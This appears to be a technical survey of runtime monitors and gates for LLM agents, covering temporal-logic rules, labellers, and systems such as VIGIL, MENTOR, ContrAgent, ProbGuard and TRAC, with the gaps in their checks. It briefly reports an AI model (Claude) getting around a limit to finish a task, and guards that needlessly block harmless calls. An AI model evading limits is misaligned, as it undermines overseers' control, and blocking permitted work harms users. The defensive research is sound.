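Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user never gets to approve a proposed action. *approved*(*a*) is therefore always false, so the rule □∀*a* (*destructive*(*a*) → ◆*approved*(*a*)) reduces to □∀*a* ¬*destructive*(*a*), which bans all destructive actions. A filter for risky kinds of action would have given the same verdicts. In banking, users and attackers both want the agent to move money, so the rules flagged nearly all the attacks and most of the legitimate tasks.

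Whether these benign runs lacked approval is debatable, because a user who asks an agent to pay a particular bill has arguably already approved that payment. Kekatos and colleagues count only a response to a proposed action as approval. A labeller might avoid some of the false alarms if it also extracted permissions from the request, as Anand and colleagues' labeller does with the route.

STAC includes later user messages, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain words of permission before the harmful step. In τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service runs, the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%) contain explicit permission before a change. Logs can therefore contain approvals if users have a chance to give them. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well the five rules would detect attacks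 when approvals are present.

Where the logs did contain relevant history, a more specific rule worked better. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the transaction history contains the recipient's account number. In the other, the number appears only in the text of an email from an attacker. The sequence of tools is the same, but the following rule separates the two runs:

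□∀*p* (*transfer*(*p*) → ◆*known_payee*(*p*))

This rule flagged 24.0% of benign banking runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule on moving money, but its detection rate was also lower, at 70.0% compared with 79.2%. Across 700 benign banking runs pooled from all the recorded models, it removed 75 false alarms and added none. Rules like this rely on the recorded origin of each value, so developers have to protect those records from forgery.

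Kekatos and colleagues propose that logs record twelve fields for every event. For the train ticket, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Monday, 14:05 |
| `actor` | The booking agent |
| `tool` | `book_ticket` |
| `action` | Payment |
| `object` | One ticket for the 7:05 train, $94 |
| `recipient` | The railway |
| `source` | The fare search at 14:02 |
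| `approval_id` | The user's approval at 14:04 |
| `session_id` | The session for this trip request |
| `state_before` | No booking |
| `state_after` | Ticket booked |
| `trust_domain` | The railway's own booking system |

The benchmarks of attacks and unsafe behaviour they examined record the tool and action, and sometimes the object or recipient. None records clock times, approval identifiers, session identifiers, the states before and after the call, or trust domains. The software around an agent could add the missing fields with little work, since it has the information when it makes the call, but `approval_id` will stay empty if nobody asks the user for approval.

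### Binding a general rule to a particular run

Many rules don't name the objects they apply to. For example, "Validate an intermediate result before using it" could refer to a different file or value in every run. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) binds such rules to the objects that appear in the log. It monitors agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from other companies.

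In their main example, an agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera. One step estimates the camera's own motion and outputs the estimate *M*. A later step uses *M* to pick out moving objects such as pedestrians. The agent checks the format of the final output, but nothing ever validates *M*. The general rule can be written as:

□∀*x* ((*needs_validation*(*x*) ∧ *use*(*x*)) → ◆*validated*(*x*))

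VIGIL applies this rule in three steps:

1. It converts each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and a limited record of the output. Reading a file becomes the same kind of event whether the agent uses a dedicated tool or types a command.
2. An LLM translates the skill's written rules into a formal policy language, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. The software reports any clause that it can't connect to the log.
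3. A solver checks each rule against the events and identifies the event that breaks it.

In the example, the solver looks for an earlier validation of the same *M* that the later step uses. It finds none, so it identifies the step that uses *M* as the violation. Validating a different file would not have prevented the violation.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which they had labelled as violations. It detected 69 of the violations (95.8%) and raised 8 false alarms, so 89.6% of its alarms were correct. When they removed argument values from the events, detection fell to 63.9%, which is strong evidence that events need to carry data. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, they confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alarms.

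The remaining errors came from both the log and the translation. In one run, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required between the two steps. The log showed only that the agent had run the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. In another, the written rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The LLM left out the word "bulk" when translating the rule, so VIGIL raised a false alarm when the agent moved a single appointment.

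VIGIL treats the log as complete, so any event that isn't in the log counts as not having happened. A monitor needs an assumption like this to conclude that a validation is missing, but as the script example shows, the assumption fails for anything that happens inside a script.

### When the labels are uncertain

Noisy runtime verification is the study of what a monitor can still conclude from an unreliable record. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) models four kinds of error: the record may lose an event, repeat one, swap two neighbouring events, or replace one event with another. The last kind, which the paper calls corruption, includes wrong labels.

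Two questions guide much of this research. One is which properties are immune to a given kind of error. The other is when a verdict based on a noisy record can be trusted. For three of the rules for an agent, the table shows whether a verdict of "violated" is reliable if only one kind of error can occur:

| Rule | Loss | Repetition | Swapping | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
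| No payment until confirmation | No | Yes | No | No |
| New confirmation for each payment | No | No | No | No |

A recorded deletion proves a violation, because losing, repeating or swapping events can't make a deletion appear if none happened. The lack of an alarm is much weaker evidence that no deletion happened, because the record may have lost one. The payment rules can also raise false alarms. If the record loses a confirmation, an approved payment looks unapproved. Under the strictest rule, recording one payment twice also causes a false alarm, because the copy looks like a second payment.

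If any label could be wrong, no verdict in the table is certain, so a monitor needs a model of which errors are possible. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) describes how to build monitors from such a model and proves them optimal for it. A simple way to use an error model is to follow every trace that could have produced the record and give a verdict only if it is the same for all of them.

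In the calendar example, a cautious labeller could report that the user's reply may or may not be a confirmation. After the payment, the rule is violated if the reply was not a confirmation and still undecided if it was, so the monitor should output "unknown". This differs from "undecided" because the doubt is about a past event, and further tool calls may never resolve it. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) makes a related point, that the usual third truth value is not enough when messages to the monitor can go missing. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) develops a different three-valued semantics, which handles delayed and lost messages as well as events that carry data.

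Small error rates add up over a long run. If a labeller is right about each event 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of labelling 100 events without a mistake. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with a monitor that has to infer facts from images. It uses a calibration sample to obtain statistical guarantees for the monitor's output.

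One version of their monitor predicted the facts at each moment and rebuilt the history from them. Another directly predicted how clearly each time-dependent part of the rule was satisfied or violated. On a test with pedestrians at a crossroads, the first version gave tighter guarantees over short periods, while the second's were up to four times tighter over long ones. An agent's labeller could be calibrated on hand-labelled logs in the same way, but the guarantee would hold only while new runs resembled those logs. New tools or unfamiliar ways of saying "yes" could invalidate the guarantee.

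### Facts the trace does not contain

Even a perfect labeller can't supply a fact that the trace doesn't contain. The trip request is for "the cheapest train or flight to Chicago that arrives before noon on Tuesday". The booking normally includes the arrival time, so the monitor can check it once the labeller resolves details such as the time zone. But whether the trip is the cheapest depends on the price of every other suitable trip, including those the agent never looked up.

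Data-carrying events make it possible to write out the weaker rule from earlier, which forbids booking a trip when the record already shows a cheaper suitable one. Let *seen*(*y*) mean that a search has returned trip *y*, and let *suitable*(*y*) mean that *y* goes to Chicago and arrives before noon on Tuesday:

□∀*x*∀*y* ((*book*(*x*) ∧ ◆*seen*(*y*) ∧ *suitable*(*y*)) → *price*(*x*) ≤ *price*(*y*))

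An agent that stops searching too early can still satisfy this rule, even if its log is complete, as VIGIL assumes. A complete log records everything the agent did but not every fare on sale, so a cheaper fare may exist that isn't in the log.

Elkoussy and Perez's language can express a check that every name, file path or number in an agent's final answer appeared in some tool output. If the agent tells the user that the cheapest ticket costs $94, this check can reveal that the agent made up the number, but not whether $94 was the lowest price.

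A developer can reduce the gap by requiring certain searches before any payment, for example one for trains and one for flights. The rule must state this requirement explicitly. In Anand and colleagues' system, for instance, a field that was never filled in has the value "null", and a rule that depends on an earlier lookup must separately require that the lookup took place. The monitor can then verify that the agent searched the required sources and chose the cheapest suitable result. The user may still find a lower fare on a website the developer didn't include.

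## Blocking an action before it happens

A gate can prevent an unapproved payment by holding the call and stopping it before the tool runs. A monitor can detect some violations that no gate can prevent, such as a missed deadline.

### What halting can enforce

The basic result on prevention comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A monitor that watches a run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties.

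Suppose the monitor halts every unacceptable run and never interferes with an acceptable one. It halts a run based only on the events so far and the action about to follow, so it would also halt every other run that begins the same way. None of those runs can be acceptable, so the events up to and including the halted action form a bad prefix. Every unacceptable run therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the policy a safety property by definition.

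A halting monitor can enforce "no payment until confirmation" by ending the run just before an unconfirmed payment. It cannot enforce "the trip is eventually booked", because ending the run before the agent has booked the trip prevents the booking.

### Editing and delaying actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress a single action and let the run continue, or insert actions of its own. For example, the rule that a log entry must follow every payment is not a safety property in a run without a fixed end, because the entry could always come later. But a monitor can hold each payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both. If the agent never writes the entry, the payment never goes through.

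This method covers infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. For example, under a rule that requires logging, the run so far becomes acceptable again after each log entry.

Delays are harder to use with an agent, because the model needs a tool's reply to choose its next step. If the model waits for a receipt before writing the log entry, and the gate waits for the log entry before releasing the payment, the entry is never written and the payment is never released. The gate could send the model a made-up receipt, but the model would then act on false information. Refusing the call and explaining what must come first is usually better. A gate can insert a routine log entry, but to insert a missing booking it would have to choose the train itself.

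### Actions a gate can only observe

Halting a run prevents a violation only if the monitor can stop the action that causes it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore separates the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. It generalises the definition of safety to cover this distinction, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be enforceable.

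"Every invoice is paid within 30 days" is a safety property, but a gate cannot enforce it, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes with an invoice unpaid, and a gate cannot stop time from passing. A gate can enforce "No invoice is paid after 30 days" by blocking late payments.

An agent's gate also cannot control what the user writes or what a tool has already done. It can withhold a tool's reply from the model, but this does not undo the tool's effects. If such an event would complete a violation, the gate has to stop an earlier action to prevent it. For example, if a travel company might pass on the reason for a trip, the gate has to stop the agent from telling the company the reason.

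### Where a gate can hold an action

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, maps this distinction onto three common parts of agent systems. LangGraph is a framework for building an agent as a graph of steps, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents. Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, can hold some operations in each, provided that a developer has installed it around them:

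| System | Operations the gate can hold | Events it can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Starting the graph, explicit state updates, guarded tool calls | Steps inside the graph, model calls, completions, errors |
| MCP | Tool calls, reads of outside resources | Results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | Outgoing messages, task requests, cancellation requests | Status updates, responses, failures |

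If an agent delegates a booking to another company's agent, the gate can block the request. Once the request goes out, the gate receives only the updates the other agent sends back.

Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation of a safety property under four conditions:

1. Every action with an effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate checks one action at a time against the effects that have actually occurred.
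3. It rejects every action that would make the record unacceptable.
4. A rejection, or a failed check, really does stop the action.

The proof is by induction. The empty record is acceptable, a blocked action leaves the record unchanged, and a released action has passed the check. The conditions are easy to break in practice. If two payments of $150 arrive together under a $200 limit and the gate checks both before either goes through, both will pass, even though they total $300. RefineAct breaks the fourth condition when it lets a rejected call through after three retries.

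The proof also depends on separating attempts from effects. If a monitor adds a blocked payment to its trace, the payment rule becomes "false" and stays false, so the gate will block every later payment, including those the user approves. To recover after blocking a payment, the gate must test each proposed payment against the formula and restore the formula's earlier state if it blocks the payment. A separate audit log can still record the attempt.

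In a scripted test, Ferrando combined two monitors for an agent that repairs computer systems. One required a recent approval and a recent backup before a repair, and the other checked the destination and text of reports. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. All six went through without a monitor, two went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. The monitors blocked no safe requests. In another test, the agent received approvals through LangGraph and sent reports through MCP. A gate that received only the MCP events blocked both legitimate reports because the approvals never reached it.

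### When an exact gate exists

A gate that controls every action still needs a program that can tell acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves exactly when such a program can exist.

Let *B* be a set of forbidden finite traces. The empty trace is not in *B*, and every continuation of a forbidden trace is forbidden too. A monitor is exact if it stops every action that would turn a permitted trace into a forbidden one, and no others. The set *B* is decidable if some program halts on every finite trace with a correct answer to whether the trace is in *B*. The theorem is that an exact monitor exists if and only if *B* is decidable:

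- If *B* is decidable, the monitor can run the deciding program on the trace so far plus the proposed action.
- If an exact monitor exists, it can serve as the deciding program. Give it the trace one action at a time. If the trace is permitted, so are all its prefixes, and the monitor never stops. If the trace is forbidden, the monitor stops at its first forbidden prefix.

If *B* is undecidable, every monitor blocks some permitted traces or passes some forbidden ones. It must make infinitely many such errors, because a programmer could correct a finite list by hand, which would make *B* decidable. A monitor that avoids one kind of error entirely must therefore make infinitely many of the other.

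The LTL rules considered so far are all decidable once the labeller has supplied the facts, and so is "never delete a file" if every deletion is visible as an action. A rule can be undecidable when it concerns what a piece of text would do. An example is the rule that an agent must never send anyone a script that would delete a file when run. If a deletion is added to the end of a program that otherwise deletes nothing, the resulting script deletes a file exactly when the original program finishes, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. But a gate on the recipient's computer could still stop the deletion.

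The theorem does not establish how often a monitor will err in ordinary use. If messages have a maximum length, there are finitely many, so an exact check exists in principle, although no general method can construct it for every length. Amer and colleagues recommend that an undecidable policy specify which errors are acceptable and at what rate.

### MENTOR: from a manual to a game

MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, blocks agent actions that would violate a company's written procedures and advises the agent on what to do next. Three LLM agents build its specification once for each procedure manual. A translator writes the formal rules, and an evaluator writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the labels with the rules' verdicts and sends any disagreements back to the translator, which can revise the rules or dispute the label. An orchestrator settles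 the remaining disputes by consulting the manual. The loop stops when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right but does not prove it.

For the company travel manual, with its distance check before any booking, the rules for one route are:

- (¬*train* ∧ ¬*flight*) W *checked*: no booking before the distance check.
- □(*short* → □¬*flight*): no flights once the check has returned less than 500 km.
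- ◇(*train_ok* ∨ *flight_ok*): a successful booking by the end of the run.

The manual's conditions for business class form a separate constraint on the arguments of a call. A solver checks each call against this constraint and, if the call breaks it, looks for argument values that would be allowed.

The software then converts the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a call, and the environment chooses the result. Each position stores what the rest of the run still has to satisfy, as in formula progression. A call that breaks a rule leads to a losing position, and "done" leads to the winning position only if no obligation is open.

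At each position, the software marks calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It separately marks calls that advance an open obligation. Looking ahead matters when rules interact. Suppose a manual requires the agent to archive a report before finishing and forbids archiving after logging out. Logging out before archiving the report breaks neither rule by itself, but the agent then can't finish without breaking one, so the gate should block the logout.

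### The trip from Toronto to Chicago

The employee in this example wants business class but gives no urgent reason, which the manual requires. MENTOR handles the agent's calls as follows:

| Proposed call | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book a train | Blocks it and suggests a distance check | No distance check yet |
| 2. Book a flight | Blocks it and suggests a distance check | No distance check yet |
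| 3. Check the distance | Allows it; the result is 700 km | Needed before booking |
| 4. Book a business-class flight | Blocks it and suggests economy | No urgent reason |
| 5. Book an economy flight | Allows it; the airline confirms | Fulfils the booking obligation |
| 6. "Done" | Allows it | No open obligation |

If the agent had tried to finish after the distance check, MENTOR would have refused and reminded it of the booking.

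The run follows the manual, but the employee asked for business class and got economy. Some employees would rather not travel than fly economy, or would have mentioned an urgent reason if the agent had asked. MENTOR could not yet enforce a rule such as "Ask me before you pay", because it checks only tool calls and Anand and colleagues exclude tasks that require talking to people.

MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. The "prompt shield" returns a refusal and a suggested call as text, which the agent may ignore. The "token shield" changes the probabilities of the model's next token (a word or part of a word) while the model is writing a call. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that can lead only to forbidden tool names, and raises it for tokens that continue a useful call. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial model providers may not provide.

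### How well MENTOR works

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight domains from three benchmarks. Their main measure was the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five of five attempts. The table gives results with the prompt shield for two commercial models on MANTRA, a benchmark from the same research group:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
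|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (such as installing software) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (such as treating patients) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so the smallest gains could be chance. Part of the benefit is consistency across runs. On airline tasks, Haiku 4.5 succeeded in an average of 67% of runs both with and without MENTOR, but with MENTOR it completed more tasks in all five of five runs.

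On AgentOrca, the second benchmark, weaker models gained more. Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, succeeded in all five attempts on 0% of banking tasks on its own and 76% with the prompt shield. The stronger Qwen3.6 improved from 82% to 90%.

The researchers left the third benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scoring does not check the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, the simulated registration tool returns the right answer whatever the agent enters. When Qwen3 ran without MENTOR, 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes had registered a patient with data that did not match the agent's own lookups, compared with none when it ran with the prompt shield.

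Three existing systems served as baselines on MANTRA. AgentSpec enforces written rules, Progent has an LLM write rules for individual calls during the run, and DynaGuard uses an LLM judge. Gemma 4, another small model, completed 51% of operations tasks in all five attempts when it had no gate, 62% with AgentSpec, 47% with Progent, 28% with DynaGuard and 72% with MENTOR's prompt shield. With Qwen3.6 on the same tasks, however, AgentSpec did better than MENTOR, with 84% of single runs succeeding compared with 79%.

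The baselines often failed because they blocked a call without offering a usable alternative. On a business-class request like the one above, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five of those the agent never booked a flight. In one airline task, DynaGuard misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

MENTOR's results depend heavily on which model writes the rules. With rules written by Claude Opus 5, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of operations tasks. With rules from the least successful of the other models, it did so on 34%.

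### Why refusing "done" cannot make an agent finish

A gate that refuses "done" while the trip is unbooked enforces the formula ¬*done* W *booked*. This is a safety property, and the gate can block the event that would complete a violation. But the user wants ◇*booked*, which means that the trip is eventually booked. An agent that repeats the same search forever satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

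Real runs also have limits on time and money. In the MANTRA tests, an agent could make at most 40 calls, and MENTOR stopped refusing "done" after 25, even if obligations were still open.

Advice given with a blocked call helps only if the agent follows it. In one MANTRA task, a Llama 3.1 agent had to treat a patient with low magnesium. It tried to give the patient milk without checking the inventory, so the prompt shield blocked the call and returned an instruction to check first. The agent made other calls instead, tried the milk again, and ended the run without treating the patient. With the token shield, it checked the inventory, found cheese and completed the treatment.

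The token shield adds 0.5*b* to the probability of a token that continues a useful call, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The counter *b* starts at 1 and grows by one at each step where the agent does not make the call. Suppose there is only one such token, with a probability of 1%, and the shield has ruled out no others. At *b* = 1, its probability rises to (0.01 + 0.5) / 1.5, or 34%. At *b* = 10, it rises to (0.01 + 5) / 6, or about 84%. The agent therefore becomes more likely over time to try to book the train, but the booking can still fail if the train is full.

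The MPI-SWS page *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems* describes the group's wider project, which aims to guarantee that agents eventually achieve desired goals. For a booking agent, any such guarantee must assume that a suitable seat exists and that the booking system will eventually accept the request.

If the goal may be impossible, the specification should allow the agent to stop without achieving it, as in ◇(*booked* ∨ *unavailable*). The value of *unavailable* should come from the booking system's reply, not the agent's own statement. Otherwise, the gate keeps the agent working when it should stop and report the problem. This could encourage the "persistence" that Anthropic found in its incidents, where Claude got around a limit because the limit prevented it from doing the task.

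### Contracts between an agent and its environment

An agent can also fail to meet an obligation because something outside its control went wrong. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, which distinguishes these failures from the agent's own violations. Each contract contains an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee the agent must meet. For example, a contract may assume that a company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service sends invalid data, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

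ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call makes a violation permanent. For example, the rule □(*refund* → ◇*notify*) requires the agent to notify the customer at some point after every refund, so it never causes a block during the run. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any open obligation and records a violation if the agent still does not meet it. A stricter version, □(*refund* → ○*notify*), requires the notification to be the agent's next action. ContrAgent can then block any other call after a refund, but it still cannot make the agent send the notification.

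The researchers tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 simulated customer-service tasks. On tasks that the rules permitted, the agent reached the goal 91% of the time without ContrAgent and 90% with it. On tasks that the rules forbade, ContrAgent raised the rate of correct blocking from 32% to 98%. Putting the rules in the prompt instead gave 94% correct blocking, but success on permitted tasks fell to 64%. The contracts came from the benchmark's own structured rules, so the test shows little about errors in translating ordinary requests. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not retry after a block, although it was allowed to.

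### Acting on a prediction

A gate can block a payment when the agent proposes the call, so it doesn't need to predict the payment. Prediction is more useful when the violation would be caused by something the gate can't stop. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After the robot has left, it can break this rule without taking any further action, because time keeps passing.

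ProbGuard learns from recorded runs how an agent tends to behave. It reduces each moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as "stove on" and "robot in kitchen", and treats each combination as a state. It estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting past transitions, with a small correction for possible transitions missing from the recordings. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onward, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

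Suppose a booking agent has found a ticket. At each step, it pays without asking with probability 0.1, asks the user with probability 0.6, and keeps searching with probability 0.3. If asking removes the risk, the probability *x* of an eventual violation satisfies *x* = 0.1 + 0.3*x*, so *x* is 1/7, or about 14%. The probability of staying safe is about 86%, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 would intervene even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

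Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

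At the strictest setting, stopping runs reduced unsafe outcomes by 38 percentage points, but it also reduced completed tasks by 49 points. Warnings let far more tasks finish but left more unsafe runs.

The same trade-off appeared with a simulated self-driving system that does not use an LLM. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in safe runs and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in one scenario only 0.01 seconds ahead. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the extra warning time was of little use.

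The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. If stopping a harmless run costs *C* and a violation costs *H*, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). If a lost task costs $20 and a wrong ticket costs $300, the threshold is about 6%. This threshold is useful only if the estimated probability is accurate. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each scenario or task, but by their own analysis they would need between 530 and 100,000 to guarantee the household model's accuracy. The estimate can also be wrong if the model's states leave out something relevant, such as whether the user has already approved the payment.

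*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from the uncertain results of its actions, and the system updates its probabilities after each step. For a software repair agent, the system can estimate the highest achievable probability of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of steps to completion. Both figures assume the best choice at every step, so a real agent may do much worse. If the lowest expected number of steps is high, that would still be a good reason to end a run that is over budget. The paper demonstrates a prototype on one repair agent but does not measure whether its alerts prevent failures.

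A gate may also have to act on a probability because its information about the present is uncertain. Suppose a private message leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5% of such messages. If their errors are independent, the chance of a leak is 0.25%, but if they miss the same messages, it is 5%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however the errors are related. On benchmarks for agents that use tools or a command line, its method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods. If the detectors' individual error rates are right, a hidden correlation will not cause a gate that relies on such a bound to underestimate the risk, but the gate may block some actions whose true risk is low.

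## LLM judges and formal monitors on rules about order and history

A developer who doesn't want to write formulas can give an LLM judge the log and the rules in English and ask which actions broke a rule. If judges did this reliably, much of the work on translation and labelling would be unnecessary. Rules about order and history, such as "no payment until confirmation", are a good test because a formal monitor applies them without error when it has the right facts.

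### How TRAC divides the work

In TRAC, the system by Alamdari and colleagues, the LLM has a smaller task than an LLM judge does. It only labels each step, while formula progression tracks what is still required, so the LLM doesn't have to remember which payments still need a confirmation. TRAC reads only the agent's inputs and outputs, so a company can use it with a model whose internals it can't inspect. Developers can add or remove rules during a run because each rule remains a separate formula.

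Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts are sound if the labeller never assigns a wrong fact or omits a relevant one. In that case, TRAC reports "violated" only after a bad prefix and "satisfied" only after a good prefix, because progression rewrites a formula to "false" or "true" only in those cases. The proof assumes that the labels match the events, so its guarantee does not hold when a label is wrong.

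The theorem covers the basic version of TRAC, which can report only one violation of each rule. For their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues used a version that restarts the original formula after every verdict of "violated" or "satisfied". This version also finds later violations, but restarting changes the meaning of some formulas. For example, ¬*pay* W *confirm* forbids payment before confirmation. In the run "confirm, pay", the confirmation satisfies the formula, which then restarts. The monitor then reports the payment as a violation because there has been no confirmation since the restart. A developer can avoid this false alarm by replacing *confirm* with a fact that stays true, such as "the user has confirmed".

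### Finding violations in three simulated environments

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with LLM judges on logs from three simulated environments. Several LLM agents produced the logs. The agents had received the rules in advance but sometimes broke them. The last column of the table gives the share of facts that six different models labelled correctly:

| Environment | Agent's task | Rules | Example of a rule | Labelling accuracy |
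|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | Prepare a meal | 4 | Examine an item immediately after taking it | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | Measure a temperature | 5 | Measure a substance before putting it in a box | 98–99% |

Each method had to identify every violation in the log:

- A zero-shot judge received the log and the rules in English.
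- A few-shot judge also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- A label-assisted judge received the same examples and a correct list of the facts true at each step, which it had to accept as given.
- TRAC used an LLM only as its labeller.

In the paper's chart of F1 scores, averaged over 40 runs, TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as its labeller, it outperformed the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run. The judges often missed violations and often flagged compliant actions.

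Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores. With those labels, the judges only had to apply the rules, so their main difficulty was applying rules rather than recognising individual events.

The soundness theorem's condition did not hold in practice. In IPC-Trucks, more than one label in five was wrong, whichever model did the labelling. TRAC could still come first because a wrong label matters only if it changes a verdict, and a mistake about one package usually doesn't affect the rules for the others. Restarting the formulas also limits how long an error can last. Small and large models had almost the same accuracy, so a stronger labeller might not have helped. This may be because some facts, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier actions.

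### Longer gaps, more rules and more facts

Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial traces in which labelling was trivial, to find out what made the rules hard for judges. A typical step reports a red oval, the number 19 and a deer. The combinations are random, so a model can't use knowledge of the world to guess what comes next, as it might guess that a payment follows an invoice.

The simple rule was ◇(*A* ∧ ○◇*B*), which requires *A* to occur at some point and *B* at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives. In a small version, a toucan must appear, then a crane or a pelican, then a deer. The full version has four levels of such choices, giving 16 acceptable routes. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

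| What the researchers varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance; frontier models remained accurate | Frontier models also declined; smaller models fell to chance |
| Rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined markedly | Frontier models also declined |
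| Objects described in each step | Smaller models declined; frontier models remained accurate | Frontier models also declined |

"Frontier" here means the strongest models the researchers used. Their list contains four models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B) and three from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

The experiments do not fully separate the causes of failure. The traces grew longer as the gap widened, so some of the decline may come from the amount of text. In the test of several complex rules, the typical gap was about 23 steps with one rule but 117 with five, so a drop between those two points could come from the added rules or the wider gap.

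The researchers presented seven rules in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula, but no format reliably improved accuracy across models and rules. They did not run TRAC on the artificial tests, because with correct labels it would have made no mistakes.

### What the comparison measures

Alamdari and colleagues determined the correct verdicts by running the same monitor with perfect labels, computed from the state of each environment. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose them by interpreting an English rule differently from the formula.

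One TextWorld rule lets the agent take a knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. If it doesn't, the violation counts at the fourth step, not when the agent takes the knife. A judge that flagged the earlier step would have found the right problem but reported it at the wrong time. The instructions stated this convention, so the scoring fairly tested whether judges could follow exact rules. But someone who wants to know whether the agent took the knife needlessly may not care which step the judge names.

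The researchers also assumed that their starting formulas were correct. Software converted the truck rules from a planning language, and the researchers translated the others by hand. With rules from an ordinary user, translation errors and anything the user left unsaid could also cause TRAC to make mistakes. Its advantage also depends on the log. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that formal monitoring of agents adds value exactly when the log contains trustworthy history, as it did in the simulated environments.

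In the artificial tests, the judges had no tools and were prompted to answer only "VALID" or "INVALID", but a developer could lift these restrictions. A judge that can run code could search a trace for *A* and then for a later *B* in a few lines, however far apart they are. Such a judge would in effect be writing a formal monitor, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest LLM-written monitors as future work.

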